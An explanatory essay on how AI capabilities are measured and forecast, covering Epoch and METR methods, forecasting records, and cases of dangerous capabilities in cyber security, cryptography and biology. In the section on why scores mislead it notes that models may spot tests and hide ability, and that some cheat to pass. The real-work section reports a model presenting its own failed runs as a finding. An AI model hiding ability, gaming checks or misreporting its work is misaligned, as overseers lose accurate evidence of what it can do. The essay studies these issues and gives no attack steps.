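Once every leading model scores above 95% on a benchmark, it can't show which model is best or how fast the models are improving, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks statistically, while METR measures tasks by how long they take a person.

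### Epoch AI's index

Exam boards often have to compare students who sat different papers. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies their method, item response theory, to AI models. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't have to take them all. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

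A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. The score is close to 0% when the model's ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and close to 100% when its ability is far above it.

Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the old test, model Y takes only the new one, and both score 50%. Those scores aren't enough to rank them, but model Z takes both tests and scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. According to the formula, Z's ability is 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's. The new test is therefore 20 points harder, and Y is 20 points more able than X, although they never took the same test. Epoch AI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, and gives a range of uncertainty for each ability.

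The curve also explains why tests become less useful for measuring progress as models improve. If a model's ability rises from the test's difficulty to 10 points above it, its score rises from 50% to 73%. The same 10-point gain, from 30 points above to 40, raises its score only from 95% to 98%.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

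*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. The method is well suited to this because it uses only test scores, without assumptions about compute or release dates. But the units are a convention, set by Epoch AI fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a rise from 160 to 170 need not matter as much in practice as a rise from 130 to 140.

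A single overall score can also hide differences in the ability a forecaster cares about. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone, by 167 to 164. A forecaster worried about attacks on software would have done better to use the software engineering score than the overall ranking.

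### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

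chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is the steepness of the curve, and H is the time horizon. The table shows the curve for an imaginary model with H = 8 hours and b = 0.6.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |

This model's horizon at 80% success is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Real models have a similar ratio. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

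The 8 hours in an 8-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

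The people METR times haven't seen the project before, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. Someone who knew the project well would probably be faster, which means the time horizons overstate how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

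A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months, and to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in under two years. In the years before 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach a working month and more than three and a half years to reach a working year.

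### How solid the trend is

Two statistical checks in late 2026 suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. For example, including failed human attempts, which METR's original analysis had ignored, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The main untested problem is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

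Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measuring progress in human time may have made it look somewhat faster than it was while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

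Horizons measured on different sets of tasks also aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give roughly 70 hours by November, not 27. The early estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests.

These errors matter less to a forecaster than they seem, because the trend is so steep. If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor of 2.3, models will reach any given task length about four months later than expected. A mistake about the doubling time matters much more, because its effect grows every year.

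### How forecasts of test scores have fared

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest with prizes. Professional forecasters predicted the best score that AI systems would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

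| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 13% | 50% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Resisting images designed to fool a model | 70% | 67% |

Results in mathematics and general knowledge were above the range that the forecasters had thought 90% likely. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected a mathematics score above 50% by 2025, because the best model at the time scored about 7%. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50% three years ahead of that forecast. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind had built to test its scaling rule, held the general-knowledge record.

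Both large misses were on tests of language models, whose developers had just found better ways to use compute. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which measures a kind of safety. This pattern is uncomfortable, though it comes from only one year and four tests.

Experts also did badly on a longer forecast. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

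Forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly good arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but the best result, from GPT-5, was just over 2 hours. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year compared with every 185 in 2024, but there had been no great jump. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared GPT-5 with the "AI 2027" scenario, which had a score of 85% on a well-known software benchmark by the end of August, when the actual record was about 75%.

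Then the error changed direction again. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, but METR used harder tasks to get it, so the comparison probably makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

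Benchmark trends have therefore been a fair guide to the direction of AI progress but only a rough guide to its speed. They have been least accurate when developers found a new way to use compute. They have still been much more reliable than project counts were before GPT-3, but someone who needs a safety measure in place before a model reaches a given score should plan to have it ready at least a year before the trend predicts that score.

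### Why scores can mislead

The most obvious limit of benchmarks is saturation, which also affects time horizons. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person 8 hours or longer. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of specialist work. For example, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours.

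Test questions also leak into training data, because developers collect text from the web and people post questions and answers there. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both sets. Developers can also train a model on problems very like those in a test without copying any of them, which is harder to detect.

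Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of ordinary use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability. This matters more for tests of dangerous behaviour than for a mathematics exam, where a model has little reason to hide its ability. Some models also cheat. METR searches its results for runs in which a model got a passing score without doing the task, and people then check the suspicious ones.

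Finally, outsiders can't test models they don't have access to. METR publishes time horizons for public models and warns readers not to treat these as a complete record of the most capable models. Even when METR has access, testing takes at least a week or two. Public benchmark charts therefore lag behind the models that developers use internally, and the lag matters more when horizons double in under four months. Outside evaluators can learn more if a developer gives them internal access, but they may have to keep much of what they learn secret, as METR did at Anthropic.

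### Real work and reliable work

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two had roughly the same score on the Capabilities Index.

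An average of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment. The model set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A manager would have had to notice the mistake and have the experiment rerun.

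The all-or-nothing standard also makes progress look slower than it is, because a model could improve from 65% to 95% on every task and still fail them all. In addition, the result "none of the tasks" excludes a basic chart-making task that AI had already learned to do. Epoch AI dropped it from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

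Google's *Humanity's First Exam* tests how reliably models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

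These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. But even small failure rates add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it has a 54% chance of completing 20 steps correctly and a 5% chance of completing 100.

For someone trying to do harm, a model's best performance may matter more than its typical performance. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. If failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them, an unreliable model can still be dangerous. Reliability matters more when one failure would expose the attacker or waste scarce materials.

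### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and these tasks also suit reinforcement learning best. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the best-known charts track the abilities that are improving fastest and give a misleading picture of the rest.

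A good deal of evidence suggests that the gap exists. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, though METR's own account rates some as borderline. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

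OpenAI's records of its own research show something similar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The curve used in the table above would predict about 87% on a three-hour task for a model with a 27-hour horizon. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

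Ramez Naam, who argued in a 2014 essay that companies had little incentive to build general AI, has used these records to dispute the time-horizon trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated the horizons METR's method would give OpenAI's and Google's models at 80% success and compared them with results from the companies' own work. By that comparison, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably do only about 12 minutes' worth of real research work.

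Naam had to infer the METR horizons from scores on the Capabilities Index, which adds uncertainty. He also acknowledges the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers give agents were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

If Naam's ratios are right, though, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a 41-fold gap is a delay of about 19 months. That would be good news, but hardly a reason to relax. Naam's more important claim is that ability at real work is also growing more slowly, so the delay keeps getting longer. Naam finds this in OpenAI's data from June to October 2026. Five months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, especially since people may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

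So far, the evidence for a large gap is much stronger than the evidence that it is widening. METR found that models were also improving on its hard-to-score tasks, and its earlier work found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the time horizons differed greatly in length.

Arvind Narayanan doubts that closing the gap in individual tasks would change everything at once. In a September 2026 note, he argued that people can hand over to AI any work they understand well enough to specify, but will keep the hard-to-define work that connects one task to the next. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet the explosion in software that some people expected has not happened. His argument is reasonable for office work and research, but it is less reassuring about a dangerous ability that consists of one checkable task, such as finding a way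 into a computer system.

### From general ability to hazardous knowledge

General test scores would be a more useful warning if models that improve on them also improve at dangerous tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, then compared it with the models' scores on many safety benchmarks. They mainly objected that several of these benchmarks mostly measured general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

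One of the benchmarks consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Scores on it were strongly related to general ability, which is bad for safety because more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge. Developers did not need to be working on weapons for this to happen, because a model that learns biology from textbooks and papers also learns some dangerous biology.

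Even when hazardous knowledge correlates strongly with general ability, models with the same general ability can differ considerably in hazardous knowledge. With a correlation of 0.9, the spread among such models would be about 44% as large as the spread among all models. Ren and colleagues also compared models of very different ability, which tends to produce stronger correlations than a comparison of only the few models at the frontier.

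Developers can deliberately weaken the relation between general benchmark scores and hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but performed about as well on other tests. A high general score is therefore a reason to test for a hazard, but doesn't prove that the hazard exists. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work or carry out an attack itself.

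## Where dangerous capabilities have appeared

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because people might misuse it. It was a general-purpose model, but in a few weeks it had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

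### How Mythos learned to find flaws

Anthropic attributes the model's strength in security to general improvement. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this strength "a direct result of that broader capability", because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in that software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

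Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, and the distinction between programming and hacking skills isn't that sharp. Developers train models heavily on programming problems with checkable answers, and working out why a program fails a test is quite similar to working out how to make it fail on purpose. But if the account is even roughly right, nobody had to start a project in automated hacking to get this result, and anyone surveying research topics would have classified the work as programming.

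Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building a working attack that uses it. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to build attacks, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

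The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners and other organisations up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws, so part of the rise may reflect extra searching. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools.

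Earlier models might therefore have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for an equally thorough search. This makes forecasting harder, because a dangerous ability can exist for months before anyone spends enough to discover it.

### How much warning the security tests gave

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their security skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models could complete apprentice-level security tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These tests showed that the ability was growing well before Mythos.

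The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also named the right ability in a forecast published in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic's announcement. The NCSC judged that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws would "highly likely" be the most significant development in AI and cyber security to 2027.

The timing was much harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a time horizon like METR's, but for security tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends.

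AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about five doublings, or more than three years at the first rate and almost two years at the second. By spring 2026, Mythos completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, which makes this comparison rough, but no reasonable adjustment would make the forecast accurate.

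The trend had also seemed solid, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of the models before Mythos. That check could reveal an unusual past model, but not whether the next model would follow the trend.

AISI's test was then no longer much use for measuring the best models. It had few long tasks, and AISI had actual human completion times for only a little over a third of the tasks, relying on expert estimates for the rest. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

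In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers wrote that no public test of building attacks was hard enough for Mythos when the company released it. Academic teams published two harder tests soon afterwards. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers had already fixed, Mythos succeeded 157 times by the intended route, compared with 15 times for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older.

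The other test, ExploitBench, gives credit for 16 intermediate steps. Mythos completed the whole task for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model completed it for any under the same conditions. But models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to complete some of the harder early steps. Someone who had this test in February would have expected the ability, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about partial credit would suggest, but nobody outside the teams building the test had it then.

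The jump was also hard to predict from general capability indices. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's internal capability index followed a clear trend until Mythos rose above it. He thinks this should surprise nobody, because Mythos was larger than its predecessors. Someone at Anthropic who knew the size of the training run could therefore have expected an unusually capable model before seeing any test results. They would still have had to guess that it would be so good at security, and outsiders didn't know the size of the run.

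### A harder network

In April, AISI's tests also found that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks but could not reliably attack hardened ones, a limit that lasted less than eight months. Help Net Security reported the test results in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

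AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was defending the network. The network was small and unlike those of most real organisations, some protections were missing, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions give good reason to doubt that the models would do as well against a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so there is less reason to doubt that ability has grown.

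On the same day, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. A company that had used the April finding to plan its defences for the next two years would have needed a new plan by the end of the year.

### A flaw in HAWK

Three months after its first announcement, Anthropic reported a different kind of discovery, about a digital signature scheme called HAWK. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers hoped it would become a US standard that could withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

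Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no users at risk.

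Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, confirmed the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

The Anthropic researcher who worked with Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Counting specialists would therefore not have predicted this discovery, because neither the model's developers nor the person running it belonged to the relevant subfield.

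A direct test of the same ability would have given little warning, because Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. General benchmarks were more helpful. Models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a year before the HAWK result, and finding a weakness in a signature scheme is largely a mathematical problem. By April 2026, Mythos had also found programming mistakes in widely used cryptographic software. This was a more specific hint, but it came only three months before the HAWK result.

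A second project shows how easily a test can miss an ability. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. At first Claude made no real attempt and replied that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher told it several times to look for something new and worth publishing, it sped up the best earlier attacks on one weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher is still secure.

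An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have recorded a failure. Claude found the improved attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

### Virology questions

Developers had an earlier scare in biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, covering knowledge that people usually pick up through experience rather than from textbooks. An answer counts only if it picks out all the true statements and no false ones, so most people would get almost none right by guessing.

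Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1%, even on test questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. The strict scoring makes the experts look worse than they are, but it applied to o3 too.

Answering a written question well does not guarantee a successful experiment, but models may have started to help with both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach.

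In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training produce a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

In both cases the test results were no longer reassuring, but they had not yet proved that the danger was real. Acting at that point seems sensible, since proof might come only from an attack. Developers have since kept and extended such safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cyber security, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

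About a year earlier, Ren and colleagues had linked general benchmarks to hazardous knowledge, which was an early sign of this problem. A forecaster who took that finding seriously and saw general scores rising had good reason to commission a harder biology test. The virology test came out only about a month before Anthropic's new safeguards.

### Danger from small, narrow projects

Mythos and o3 are both general-purpose models, but other cases suggest that AI can be dangerous without general intelligence, or even much generality. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert needs only a model with powerful abilities in one hazardous field. The article accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, do depend on AGI.

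The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used machine learning to look for new medicines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the company's test of how someone might misuse its software. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic.

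The researchers did the work for a conference on the security implications of new science, and wrote that they had not thought much about misuse before. Their company was trying to cure diseases, so a survey of its aims would not have revealed the risk.

The experiment shows that a few people with a narrow program can produce hazardous information without much money or computing power, and without any interest in AGI. How much danger it created is debatable. The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions were surely wrong. Governments also control many of the chemicals someone would need to make them, and people already know of far more poisons than anyone can use.

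That also weakens the headcount argument, because people who design drugs are part of the majority whose narrow work is supposed to be reassuring. Counting the people who work on each hazardous specialty would not help much either, because a project this small can be dangerous even if few people work in its subfield.

Models trained on genetic sequences raise similar questions on a larger scale. Evo 2, described by Brixi and colleagues in 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and related sequences and has 40 billion parameters. The usual formula gives its training compute:

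6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 was trained with about a fifth of the computing power set as the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and a fiftieth of California's threshold. Later in 2025, King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that smaller models from the same family had helped them design 16 working viruses. These infect bacteria, not people, and could lead to useful treatments. Evo 2's developers had foreseen the potential for misuse and excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

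Lowering the compute thresholds would not solve this problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the drug-discovery program would also cover a vast amount of harmless scientific software. President Biden's 2023 order tried to deal with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but a small program for designing molecules would not have. Such programs are better judged by what they do and what data they learned from than by how much compute their training took.

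General-purpose and specialised models may also be more dangerous together. A specialised model usually requires some expertise to run, and a capable general model could supply part of it. If so, neither a virology exam of the general model nor a test of the specialised model alone would measure the whole risk.

### The cases against the indicators

The table compares what five indicators showed before each case. "AGI headcount" means the number of people or projects openly working on AGI, and "direct tests" are tests of the hazardous ability itself.

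| Case | AGI headcount | Training compute | Investment | General benchmarks | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and software flaws, April 2026 | No notice of the ability | Growing for years, but no sign of which ability | Growing for years, but no sign of which ability | Coding scores rising for years, but the jump was a surprise | Rising for about two years, but the trend was about 7 months too slow |
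| HAWK, July 2026 | No notice of the ability | As above | As above | Strong mathematics results a year before | Failure a year before, related successes 3 months before |
| Virology questions, 2025 | No notice of the ability | As above | As above | A link with hazardous knowledge about a year before | Easier hazard tests about a year before |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Misleading, since the work was narrow | Far too small to attract attention | Too small to attract attention | Not applicable | None before the company's own experiment |
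| Genetic sequence models, 2025 | Misleading, since the work was narrow | Below the general legal thresholds | No specific notice | Not applicable | Developers foresaw the hazard before training |

Compute and investment were the earliest warning signs in the first three cases, but they pointed only to more capable models in general. A government could have seen from them that it needed to hire people to test the models, but not what to test first.

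General benchmarks gave some indication of which dangerous abilities would appear, because skill at programming and mathematics made certain ones more likely. Direct tests identified the specific ability but usually gave less warning. They worked best when they were much too hard for current models and gave credit for partial success. It is therefore reasonable to use general benchmarks to decide when to prepare and direct tests to decide what to prepare for. For small specialised systems, the only useful warning came from people who knew a particular system and thought about how someone might misuse it.

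Five cases are too few to rank the indicators with much confidence. An indicator that works only half the time would still succeed in all of three independent cases about one time in eight. These cases are not independent, since two of them came from the same model.

Hindsight also makes the indicators look better. Few people said in July 2025 that an Olympiad medal was a sign of trouble for HAWK, though it is easy to say so now. The table also includes only cases where a worrying ability or result appeared. Scores have risen in many other subjects without any comparable danger, and a fair assessment would count those false alarms. Nobody has a good list of them, partly because it is hard to tell whether a danger that hasn't appeared is just late.

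### From ability to harm

A model that can break into a network does no damage by itself if attackers can't use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before others found them. Anthropic expected rivals to match the model in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues thought models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Restricting access can therefore give defenders useful time, but not much.

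Most attackers are not using the best models. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, describes attacks the agency had seen since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent.

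So far, much of the extra harm has come from ordinary abilities becoming cheap, so record scores alone would have been a poor guide for forecasters. Tracking what the best open models can do and how much they cost to run is probably more useful for predicting attacks in the next few months. Record scores matter more for predicting attacks a year or two away, because cheaper models may have caught up by then.

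Defenders can use the same abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

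An attack also requires someone who wants to do the damage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to help them work faster and on a larger scale. Many criminals already make money by breaking into computers, so they have an obvious use for cheaper tools. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and they would still need materials, laboratory skills and a lot of luck.

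The same gain in ability is therefore likely to cause visible harm sooner in cyber security than in biology. A lack of visible harm in biology is less reassuring than it seems, because attempts would be rare even if models had made them much easier, and a single success could kill a great many people.
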